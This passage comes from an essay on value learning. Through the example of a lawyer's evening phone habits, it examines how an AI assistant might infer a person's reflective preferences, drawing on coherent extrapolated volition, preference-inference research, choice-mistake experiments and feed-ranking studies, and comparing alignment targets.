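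Fred's case depends partly on information, since he is wrong about his own motives. But if he knew that he hated Steve and still wanted him dead, more self-knowledge might change nothing, and the case would depend on his wish not to hate. A man raised to carry on a blood feud might wish that he hated his enemies *more*, and the same condition, taken alone, would make him worse. Yudkowsky relies on the other conditions to change such wishes, though he says he isn't sure that extrapolation would bring out the best in people.

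He also defines three measures of how far to trust the result:

- Spread is how unpredictable a person's volition is. If Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition has some spread.
- Muddle is inconsistency. A man whose volition is muddled wouldn't want a banana if he got one, and would complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person now. At a short distance, he would readily agree. At a medium distance, as with Fred and Steve, he would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

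Distance helps with Johnston's "So what?" because it lets an ideal self have less influence as it becomes more alien. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not pressing everyone to eat them. More generally, he wants it to be easier for distant selves to veto something than to demand it. If the predictions become too chaotic, he wants the AI to stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. He is stricter about what people may do for each other, and says that nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering.

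The third condition may also make agreement less likely. *CEV*, an online discussion of the proposal, includes the objection that people's ideas of who they would like to be are closer to fantasy than their everyday wishes, and so vary more between people. One suggestion in the discussion is to combine humanity's present wishes before extrapolating. But people's present ignorance would then affect the compromise that the extrapolation starts from.

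A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes extrapolation in terms of better information, more time to consider moral arguments, and better self-knowledge. In one of its examples, a man campaigns to ban green shoes, thinking he is acting out of the goodness of his heart. If he saw a printout of his emotions, he would discover his bitterness towards people who wear them and change his mind. The printout would change his mind only if he didn't want bitterness to guide him, so the example depends on a second-order attitude as well as self-knowledge.

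Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson ask in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013) whether Sobel's and Rosati's objections apply to coherent extrapolated volition. They point out that a theory like Railton's is an account of what a person's good consists in, whereas coherent extrapolated volition is a method for finding out what to do, and a method can be useful even if it is only approximately right. They also suggest that some versions could replace the single all-knowing adviser with something like a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose members would speak for different points of view. No one would have to hold a farmer's life and a singer's in the same mind, but someone would still have to decide which points of view were represented and how the votes were counted.

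Yudkowsky has a partial answer to that problem. He intends his procedure only as a starting point, good enough for an AI to work out which procedure people would prefer, so the programmers don't have to get everything right the first time. But he allows that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each endorsed by its own standards. If so, the programmers' first choice could still determine which of our possible better selves the AI followed.

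## How far reflective preferences can be inferred from conduct and speech

An assistant that aims at Mara's reflective preferences has to predict what she would prefer, or want to prefer, after thinking about her evenings. Even if its designers have settled what kind of reflection should count, the assistant has only her conduct and speech to go on, and these are consistent with very different conclusions she might reach.

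### Two models of Mara's evenings

Over thirty evenings, Mara scrolls on her phone on 24 and rings a friend on 6. The assistant explains her choices by a logistic choice rule, which turns the pull of two options into the probability of choosing each. If *d* is how much more she values scrolling than ringing, and *b* is any bias towards scrolling that doesn't reflect its value to her, the rule is:

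P(scroll) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*d* + *b*))

Each extra unit of pull multiplies the odds of scrolling by about 2.7. Mara's odds of scrolling are four to one, which requires 1.39 extra units of pull. At least two models produce that figure.

| Model | How much more she values scrolling (*d*) | Bias towards scrolling (*b*) | Total pull | Predicted scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 80% |
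| Bias model | −1 | 2.39 | 1.39 | 80% |

On the value model, Mara does what she wants. On the bias model, she values the call more by one unit, but a bias usually leads her to scroll instead. Her choices depend only on the total of value and bias, so another three hundred evenings of the same kind would make the estimate of 1.39 more precise without favouring either model. A program that only predicts whether she will scroll can use either one. But an assistant meant to help her should open the feed if the value model is right and silence the phone if the bias model is right.

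A different sort of choice would not settle the matter. Suppose Mara can set her phone each morning to lock at nine, and does so on 22 mornings out of 30. If we treat locking the phone as choosing the call, the odds are 22 to 8 and the pull towards the call is about 1.01 units, almost exactly what the bias model predicts if the bias operates only in the evening. But the value model also fits these choices if Mara values scrolling more by 1.39 units all day and has a bias of 2.40 units in the morning towards looking disciplined. To reject this explanation, the assistant has to assume that her mornings are a better guide to her values than her evenings, which may well be true but which her choices cannot confirm.

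### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, which measures how good each action would be for her in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into conduct. The planner includes all her good sense and all her biases. They assume that an observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her would teach the observer nothing more.

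Even then, every reward function fits her conduct, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly what she does. The practical consequences could be serious. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an assistant does, Mara might have a reward function under which the assistant's shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

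In other fields, people deal with this sort of problem by preferring simple explanations. Any set of measurements fits countless laws of nature, and scientists don't take most of them seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann define the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that standard, these are among the simplest explanations of Mara:

- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces what she does.
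- At every moment she wants exactly what she is doing, and she is perfectly rational.
- At every moment she wants to avoid exactly what she is doing, and she is perfectly irrational.

These explanations are absurd but short. Any explanation of Mara's conduct must contain enough information to reproduce it, and these contain hardly anything else. A sensible explanation must also state how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart in which she has the opposite values and a planner that always aims at the opposite of what she values. Reversing both takes only a few extra lines of code, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether Mara loves her friends or hates them.

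Armstrong and Mindermann prove their claim about the absurd explanations, assuming that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. That sensible explanations are more complicated is their conjecture, which they support by pointing out how much information it would take to specify even one bias, and how much people's judgments of rationality vary.

An informal version of the argument, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, describes a device that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which it presses another. We could say that the device wants to press whichever button it is pressing, and that the switch changes what it wants. We could also say that it always wants to press the first button, and that the switch makes it malfunction. With a device this simple, there may be no fact about which description is right. Mara also does one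 thing before nine in the evening and another afterwards, but her friends are confident they know which behaviour is the malfunction.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who interpret one another share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these don't come from observation alone. This doesn't mean that Mara's friends are wrong about her. One such assumption would be that she is less biased at breakfast than at ten at night, and another that hardly anyone wants to be exhausted for its own sake. With enough such assumptions, an assistant could rule out the absurd explanations and learn the rest from her conduct.

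A language model trained on human writing may learn many of these assumptions, because novels and advice columns are full of judgments about who is fooling herself. That would give it a much better starting point than a program would have with only a log of Mara's evenings. But people disagree about these judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If Mara's family would describe her evenings on the phone as rest and her firm would describe them as weakness, the model has to favour one description or express uncertainty.

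### Agents who give in to temptation

Another way to supply assumptions is to specify in advance the kinds of mistake people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that allows for false beliefs and inconsistency over time. They explain the inconsistency by hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kt*, where *t* is the delay and *k* measures her impatience. If *k* is 1 and we count in days, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. But $100 in thirty days counts as $3.23 and $110 in thirty-one days as $3.44, so she prefers the $110 for now, but when the thirtieth day comes she will prefer the $100.

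People with this weakness may or may not foresee it. In one of the program's examples, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop when neither is close. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and she goes in. Beth expects she would do the same, so she takes a longer route and reaches the café. Evans and colleagues call Alice naive and Beth sophisticated.

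The program infers preferences from such routes. It starts with many possible agents, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience and foresight, and in how randomly they act, and gives more weight to those more likely to take the observed route. In one test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. The single café trip counted for so much because the agent took Beth's detour, which makes little sense unless the agent was avoiding temptation. A program that didn't allow for inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as random error.

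Evans and colleagues put the same question to fifty people, and 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so the participants may have been almost evenly divided. Even so, most of them evidently didn't assume that people prefer whatever they choose most often. In another experiment, people who didn't know what the agent believed tended to explain the detour as a mistake, such as heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

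This improves on treating every lapse as noise. But agreement with human judges shows only that the program's assumptions match theirs, not that those assumptions are correct, and Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for further work. The program also treats the agent's undiscounted values as her preferences, so it favours what she wants while she is still far from the doughnut shop. This is plausible for Alice, but less so for someone who enjoys an impulsive evening and is glad of it afterwards.

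The program can also detect only the mistakes its designers thought of. Suppose Mara scrolls mainly because long days in court leave her unable to talk to anyone. If impatience and false belief are the only explanations available, the program will pick one of them, even though she is neither impatient nor misinformed. It might then recommend a stricter lock on the phone, when a quiet hour before the call would have helped her more.

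### Blockers, regret and what Mara says

Beth's detour is a commitment device, a step a person takes now to limit what she can do later. Suppose Mara pays £4 a month for a blocker that shuts off her feed at nine. This is better evidence than a complaint about the phone, because she pays for it. But she may have installed it to end an argument with her partner. She may also want more sleep so that she can train for a marathon and beat her brother's time, and then the blocker would serve the rivalry she disowns. The assistant could learn from the blocker that she wants to scroll less and still be wrong about what she wants to do instead.

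The assistant can infer much less if Mara has no blocker. Alice and Beth have the same tastes, but only Beth takes the detour, because only she expects to give in. Removing a blocker is also ambiguous. If Mara deletes it at ten at night, she has probably given in. If she deletes it on a Saturday morning, after noticing that she has spent her free evenings answering work emails, she may have learned something about what she wants.

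Mara's regrets can mislead the assistant about what she wants on reflection, though they may seem like more direct evidence. On most mornings after scrolling, she wishes she had gone to bed, but by then the pleasure is over and she is still tired, so she may give the tiredness too much weight. The assistant should also ask how she feels after the evenings when she rings a friend, since she may sometimes regret those too. Otherwise it will collect evidence against only one of her desires. People can also regret decisions that were reasonable when they made them. If Mara skips a call because her friend is usually asleep by nine, and then hears that the friend was awake and frightened, she may be very sorry without having been wrong about what she wanted.

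The assistant could ask Mara which of her desires she wants to act on. Her answer would be evidence of a second-order volition in Frankfurt's sense, which she might never reveal otherwise. But people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions, according to research that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions* also warns that people may hide or alter their preferences when stating them publicly. If Mara's firm supplies the assistant, she is unlikely to tell it that she would like to leave the law.

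The same essay distinguishes a person's first intuitions from her views after different amounts of deliberation. Mara might say at once that she wants to give up her phone in the evenings, decide after ten minutes that she only wants to use it less, and conclude after a week that she mostly wants less work. The assistant can record all three answers, but it needs a reason to treat one of them as her final view.

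After Mara has seen the results of her answers for a month, the assistant could show her a log of her evenings and ask whether she wants to change anything. She might approve of silencing her phone on Tuesdays but ask for it to stay on during Fridays. Corrections like this are more informative than general resolutions because she is responding to particular evenings. The way the log is presented can still influence her. If it marks each evening of scrolling in red as a broken promise, she may accept a description of her conduct that she would otherwise have questioned.

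### Choosing rules and revising choices

Economists have studied corrections of this kind with money at stake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, and then showed them where they had broken those rules. The laboratory experiment had 110 participants, mainly students at Ohio State University, and three main stages:

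1. Participants saw abstract rules for choosing between lotteries. One was transitivity, by which someone who chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. For each rule, they decided whether it should make a later choice for them or whether they would rather choose for themselves.
2. They made 33 choices between lotteries. The researchers picked lotteries for which people tend to break the rules.
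3. The researchers showed them each rule they had selected beside any choices that broke it. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Any of these decisions might determine a participant's pay. Six of the rules were standard axioms of rational choice, and another six were their opposites, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. The researchers included the opposites to find out how many participants would accept any rule an experimenter offered.

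On average, about 85 per cent of participants selected each standard rule, and about 10 per cent selected each opposite. But people who had selected a standard rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't selected it, a difference that could be due to chance. How people responded when they saw that their choices conflicted with the rules they had selected is more relevant to reflective preferences. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online study with 500 people, which concentrated on the axiom of independence. This axiom requires someone who prefers one lottery to another to still prefer it after both have been mixed in the same way with a third.

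| Conflict with a selected rule | Number | Changed the choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Opposite rules, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of standard rules are mistakes in people's own view. The laboratory results support this, since participants were much more willing to change their choices to fit a standard rule than to fit its opposite. Online, people treated independence and its opposite almost identically, which doesn't support the conclusion, though Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that answers were noisier there. Laboratory participants also left more than a third of their conflicts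 with standard rules unresolved after seeing them, perhaps partly because they were tired of revising.

The laboratory result also depends on which rules we look at. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one rule at a time. They found good evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule that removing an option someone didn't choose should not change her choice. They tested the second of these online with 451 new participants and confirmed the original findings, though the effects were smaller. They suspect that people often fail to recognize violations of the more complicated rules, even when someone points them out.

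Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the procedure and got a very different result. They left out the opposite rules, whose presence may have made the standard ones look better. They also let participants revise all their choices, not just the inconsistent ones. About 70 per cent of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that people kept the choice and in the end didn't endorse the rule. The rest were mistakes.

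Someone might break a rule of rational choice on purpose to avoid regret. In one example, two lotteries each offer a 20 per cent chance of €30, but the first offers a 62 per cent chance of at least €9 and the second only 58 per cent. The first looks better, but it has a 20 per cent chance of paying nothing when the second would have paid €30. A person who would hate to see that happen might reasonably choose the second. If so, an assistant should take her wish to avoid regret into account as one of her preferences, though it may also be a sign of error.

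Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries for which this motive might matter, so 70 per cent isn't an estimate for choices in general. The rule in this example was also the only one of their four for which intentional violations didn't clearly outnumber mistakes. Still, the studies show that what people conclude on reflection can depend on how someone asks them to reflect. The studies also concern abstract rules about lotteries. Mara could follow all of these rules and still spend every evening on her phone, so consistency alone wouldn't show which of her desires speaks for her.

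The same design could test how well a language model predicts reflective preferences. After a conversation with Mara, the model would predict which of her evenings she would later wish she had spent differently. Researchers would keep the predictions from her until she had gone through the log herself. They should also present the log in more than one way. If her answers changed with the presentation and the model still predicted them well, it would have learned how Mara responds to different procedures but not yet identified a stable preference.

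### Looking inside the person

An assistant might do better if it knew how Mara reaches her decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player called Alice holds a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been betting confidently. She may want to win money and have worked out from her cards that she probably will, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have worked out from his confidence that he probably will. The call fits both explanations. If we could see that her decision procedure used the cards and ignored Bob's manner, we would have good reason to think she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure represented the cards, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled with what they represent.

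Luke Muehlhauser suggests something similar in *The Humans Hidden Utility Function Maybe*. He draws on a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, which describes three systems that contribute to choice:

- The *model-based* system predicts what actions will lead to and plans accordingly.
- The *model-free* system stores how well actions have turned out before. An animal that has learned to press a lever for cheese may keep pressing after someone has poisoned the cheese, because this system stores the value of pressing and not the reason for it.
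- The *Pavlovian* system produces built-in responses, such as approaching food. Animals may keep approaching food even when an experimenter has arranged for it to recede as they approach.

Muehlhauser says that on reflection he might take the preferences of the model-based system, suitably extrapolated, to represent his values. He might reject the outputs of the other two systems as approximations that evolved because planning takes so much computation.

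The idea suggests a useful test for habits. If Mara's feed showed nothing but advertisements for a week and she still opened it every ten minutes, her scrolling would look like the lever pressing, and we could reasonably doubt that she scrolls for anything the feed gives her. But the test wouldn't help with her rivalry. She has planned much of her life around it, and that planning must have relied heavily on the model-based system.

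Some of what Mara values may also depend on the other systems. Muehlhauser reports Yudkowsky's warning that someone might later discover that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" The pleasure Mara takes in a friend's voice doesn't seem to result from a plan. Readers of the post add that evolution shaped the systems' combined output, so there is little reason to trust one of them alone. Muehlhauser acknowledges that it isn't clear how the systems interact, or whether the model-based one has anything like a coherent set of values.

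### Preferences about preferences

Mara's preferences about her own preferences could provide some of the missing assumptions. If she wants her desire for friendship to prevail over her desire to scroll, the assistant has a reason, independent of its designers' opinion of phones, to treat the scrolling as a bias. Armstrong calls such preferences meta-values in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. He uses them to try to combine a person's conflicting values into a single reward function, without assuming that there is one correct answer to discover. He asks only that the result be adequate, meaning that it must not lead to disaster by the person's current values, and that any strong value or meta-value must strongly influence it unless the person's other values point strongly the other way.

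Suppose the assistant gives Mara's scrolling a weight of 4 and ringing her friends a weight of 3. Her wish to be rid of the urge to scroll lowers the weight of scrolling by 2, so ringing ranks higher, at 3 to 2. But suppose she has also come to wish, after years at her firm, that other people's troubles affected her less. If this lowers the weight of ringing by 1.5, scrolling ranks higher, at 2 to 1.5.

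On this approach, Mara's second-order desires count as evidence and carry weight, but they don't automatically override her other desires. None of them needs a special status, so the approach avoids the regress objection to Frankfurt's original theory. But the assistant still needs to know how much a wish about a desire should change that desire's weight. Mara's conduct doesn't determine this, and her opinion about it would be another preference to weigh. The assistant also needs to know what makes a second-order desire strong, since her wish to be rid of the phone might be intense at breakfast but affect almost nothing else she does.

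Armstrong is fairly relaxed about this because he thinks that once people have constructed an adequate answer, they can adjust and improve it. That seems right if they can see its flaws. It is less reassuring if the first version strongly influences Mara's life, because then, like Mele's brainwashed Beth, she may judge it by preferences it helped to produce.

### Inferring some values from others

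Even a perfect interpretation of what Mara has said and done would leave out most of what she cares about, because people never get the chance to show their attitudes to most things. De Font-Reaulx makes this point in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025). He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run from one. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want one either, though he knows almost nothing about the cousin. He infers it from other things the cousin presumably values, such as health.

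De Font-Reaulx thinks that AI systems could make the same kind of inference, because people value many things for what they lead to. If Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes a vaccine would help, she will probably want the vaccine. If we see her get vaccinated, we can infer that she wants to avoid the flu. An ordinary utility function, which records only how much she wants each thing, would leave out the connection between the two desires.

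He calculates the value of an outcome by adding its value for its own sake to the difference it makes to other things the person values. Suppose Mara enjoys ringing a friend in hospital, and that this is worth 1 unit to her. She believes that a call raises the chance of the friend having a good night from 30 to 80 per cent, and the good night is worth 10 units to her. The value of the call is then:

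1 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 6

If Mara learns that the friend's sister is visiting and the friend will have a good night anyway, the value of the call falls to 1. An assistant that understood this could stop reminding Mara to ring, even if the situation had never come up before.

This method is particularly helpful for predicting reflective preferences that depend on a change of belief. For example, if the assistant knows that Mara makes her Sunday calls to cheer her friend up, it can predict, without simulating years of reflection, that she would stop once she learned that he dreads them. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do before the person learns the truth. He asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they do so only because they falsely believe that smoking hardly affects their health.

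Yet the method doesn't explain how to find the values it starts from. If the assistant wrongly assumes that Mara's only basic desire is to outdo her brother, it will correctly infer from this that she wants news of vacancies at better firms, but it will consistently serve the wrong aim. The method also assumes that people's values respond to their beliefs about consequences. De Font-Reaulx says that neuroscience overwhelmingly supports this picture, but the animal that presses the lever for poisoned cheese is an exception, and people probably have many similar habits. A system that treated all of Mara's habits as means to something would invent purposes for some of them.

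### No single true description

So far, the assistant's task has been to find Mara's values and then act on them. *The AI is the model*, an online essay on value learning, doubts that these steps can be separated. It starts by noting that a person is also a collection of atoms, and that a description of the atoms doesn't mention desires. A system needs concepts such as "person", "go" and "gym" to describe someone as wanting to go to the gym. These concepts belong to a more abstract description of the world, and the essay argues that no single level of abstraction is the true one.

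Mara's evenings illustrate this. We could describe her as a person with one set of values and a bad habit, or as a morning Mara and an evening Mara who want different things. If her partner hides her phone, he is helping her under the first description, but under the second he is siding with the morning Mara against the evening one. We could predict equally well from either description when she will ask for the phone back.

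Some descriptions of Mara are still better than others. One that left out her friends wouldn't explain why she stops wanting to ring when an operation is postponed. But several descriptions may pass all such tests, and a system that chose among them would already be assuming something about what counts as Mara's own view.

The essay also considers whether a system could turn its understanding of people into a separate list of values for another program to carry out. Since people care about how events unfold over time, the list would have to rank whole histories of the world, and it would be far too large to construct or use. A practical system would instead have to keep consulting its own model of what people mean and want. The essay concludes that "the entire FAI is the 'human values' object" (FAI is friendly AI, meaning AI that acts on human values).

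This conclusion may be too strong, because a system could still roughly summarize what it had learned, as Mara's friends can. But if the essay is broadly right, Mara couldn't check her assistant just by reading a list of the values it had assigned to her. She would also have to ask what it would do in particular cases, such as when a friend comes out of hospital the night before a hearing.

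## What value-learning systems should be aimed at

Suppose on Sunday Mara tells her assistant to silence everything after nine on weeknights. On Tuesday at ten she asks for her feed, just as she gets a call from a friend who has recently come out of hospital. The assistant's response depends on the target its designers chose.

### Gabriel's six targets

Gabriel compares six possible targets, mainly for the simple case of one person with one system. These targets would lead the assistant to treat Mara in quite different ways.

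| Target | What the assistant does on Tuesday | What it takes her real concerns to be |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Blocks the call, because she said "everything", and opens the feed | Whatever she last asked for |
| Expressed intentions | Puts the call through, because she never meant to shut out a friend in trouble | The plans behind her words |
| Revealed preferences | Opens the feed, as she does on most evenings | Whatever usually moves her |
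| Informed preferences | Puts the call through if she would take it knowing how her friend is | Her desires after correction |
| Interests | Protects her friendship and her sleep | Things that are good for her, whether or not she wants them |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do, and so also considers the friend's needs | Judgments about what is good and right, hers or her society's |

Few researchers want a system that follows instructions to the letter. King Midas's wish was granted that way, and everything he touched turned to gold. An assistant that aims at the user's intentions avoids this problem, but it needs to understand a good deal about language and social life. Intentions also leave much undecided. Gabriel notes that Bratman treats them as parts of plans whose details people fill in later. On Sunday, Mara had no view about calls from friends just home from hospital, so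 the assistant has to supply one from what it knows of her. A person can also intend something foolish or cruel.

Revealed preferences are practical to use because the evidence is plentiful and the system can respond to it quickly. But Mara's past choices don't show what she would want in emergencies she has never faced. Some of people's preferences about how others live are also malicious, and an assistant that counted every preference would count Mara's wish to see her brother fail.

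Better information wouldn't necessarily remove that wish, so an assistant aimed at informed preferences might still serve it. An assistant aimed at a more ambitious version of this target, such as coherent extrapolated volition, might serve it too, unless that version also gives weight to the kind of person she wishes she were.

Aiming at interests would avoid some of this trouble. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about what makes a life go well than about which aims are rational. Most people would say a good life includes health, security, education, relationships, a sense of self-worth and autonomy. Autonomy complicates the assistant's job, because forcing Mara to go to bed would protect one of her interests by damaging another. Interests also don't settle what anyone is entitled to. Stealing might be in Mara's interest, but it would still be wrong to help her do it.

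Gabriel prefers to aim at values because moral principles can combine the other targets. A principle might let people direct their own assistants as they like unless doing so would harm someone else. He thinks designers need principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and that they don't need to find the true moral theory first. This is a good answer to what a helper may do, but in many cases Mara's choices harm nobody and the assistant still has to decide which of her desires to serve. None of Gabriel's targets corresponds directly to what she wants to be moved by, as Frankfurt's theory would require, or to what most of her life depends on, as Noggle's would.

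### Experiments on choices and stated ideals

Most social media feeds aim at something close to revealed preferences. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified formula for ranking posts. The formula adds the probability that a user will like a post, three times the probability that she will comment on it, and ten times the probability that she will share it. It also includes the time she will probably spend on the post and penalizes things like clickbait.

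Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that Mara will like a friend's update from hospital, a 10 per cent chance that she will comment and no chance that she will share it. The three main terms come to 0.6 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. For a furious thread about a judge, the chances are 20, 20 and 10 per cent, which gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.8. The thread appears first, although Mara may wish that such threads didn't tempt her. Brown argues that a system can learn little about second-order desires from behavioural signals of this kind, and so feeds based on them tend to frustrate those desires.

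Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested an alternative in three steps:

1. They showed 898 people 52 posts about news articles and asked how much they *actually* wanted to read each article and how much they would *ideally* want to. They used the answers to train models that predict both.
2. They asked 6,488 new participants to respond to 42 of the posts. Each participant then received a recommendation for one of the other ten articles, based on the model of actual preferences, the model of ideal preferences or chance.
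3. Participants rated the recommendation and chose whether to read the article. Everyone then had to read it, whatever they had chosen, and report how they felt.

The main comparison covers the 2,504 participants for whom the two models would have picked different articles. All figures except the choice to read are averages on a seven-point scale.

| | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
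|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

With the ideal-preference model, people clicked less and enjoyed themselves less, but thought they had gained more. That model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the other was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. It isn't surprising that people felt better off after reading financial advice, and nobody checked whether they went on to save any money, so we don't know if they were better off. The word "ideally" may also have led some participants to describe a self they would like others to admire. We also can't tell from a single article whether people would stay with such a service for months, though the small rise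 in their willingness to use it again is encouraging.

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They mixed the two sets and asked each user about the tweets, including whether the user wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

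Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier. Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so at least for politics, time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

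Milli and colleagues then put together a hypothetical feed for each user from the ten tweets she rated most highly. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they had fewer tweets by the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on her own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. By contrast, Agan and colleagues had earlier found that on Facebook, ranking by stated preferences showed people less of their own racial or religious group. People may favour their own political side deliberately as well as on impulse, in which case a system that serves what they endorse will also serve this favouritism.

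There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them, so a full-scale feed might do better. Rating twenty tweets in a row is also a weak test of reflection. Stated interests can be imprecise too. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommendations, the topic people read most was among their stated interests for 77 per cent of 698 readers, but the stated interests missed much of the variety in what they clicked on.

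In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared feeds with users' broader values. They asked 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, about values such as tradition, caring and security, then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the correlation between users' values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15, with −0.23 for Democrats and only −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

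Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the gap. Posts that people liked or shared tended to match their values, but the posts they replied to matched less well, and for Democrats the match was slightly negative. X may weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If Mara replies to a stranger who says that lawyers with friends aren't working hard enough, the feed will probably show her more posts like that. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on 961 likes, shares and replies from 149 people, in a study that wasn't designed to test it.

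Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied a different question in the largest recent field test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the 2024 American election, they changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users. The study had 9,386 participants, including a control group. The five new rankings promoted content such as reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points. Users spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit and a little more on X. Their well-being didn't change measurably, and they reported slightly worse experiences.

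A feed can evidently depart from optimizing for engagement without driving its users away. But researchers chose what these feeds would promote, so we can learn little from the results about aiming at what users themselves endorse. I know of no comparable field test of a feed with that aim.

### The case against preference targets

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a general-purpose assistant shouldn't aim at preferences at all, however well it measures them. They accept that preferences can guide a system with a narrow task, such as buying groceries, because people usually know how to trade quality against price. They raise several problems for anything broader:

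- People form many of their preferences when they have to choose, by drawing on values that may have no common measure. Mara might have no overall preference between a partnership at her firm and a job with a charity. A system that scores every option with a single number has to invent one.
- Preferences change for reasons other than learning. If Mara takes up the cello and comes to love it, her new preferences aren't simply better-informed versions of the old ones. Asking what she would want with full information doesn't tell the system which set to serve.
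- Other people and social norms shape what a person wants, and some of those norms are oppressive.
- A person may prefer something that no decent assistant would help with.

They also think developers already aim at something else without describing it that way. Developers train many chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare possible answers and the system learns to produce the kind they rate more highly. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than say what they want for themselves, so their ratings are evidence about a standard.

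Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would make such standards the target. A system should meet the standards that suit its role, and the people it affects should have a say in what those are. A general assistant should do what a good assistant would do. It shouldn't assume that it knows what the person wants, or carry conclusions from one part of her life into another without reason. It should put her values ahead of her immediate requests, leave room for those values to change, and respect other people. If Mara asked about the partnership, a good assistant would help her find out what partners' lives are like and leave the decision to her. It would refuse to help her spread a rumour about her brother.

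This is an attractive description of an assistant, but it leaves open which desires speak for Mara. If her values can take priority over her requests, the assistant has to know whether Tuesday's request for the feed conflicts with a value or expresses one. Watson, Bratman and Sripada would give different answers. The proposal's main advantage is that an assistant that isn't trying to optimize Mara's life should do less damage when it misunderstands her.

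### What developers say they aim at

Some developers' published guidelines resemble this proposal. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to consider people's immediate requests, the goals behind them, their autonomy and their long-term well-being. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. Anthropic also says that Claude shouldn't serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests.

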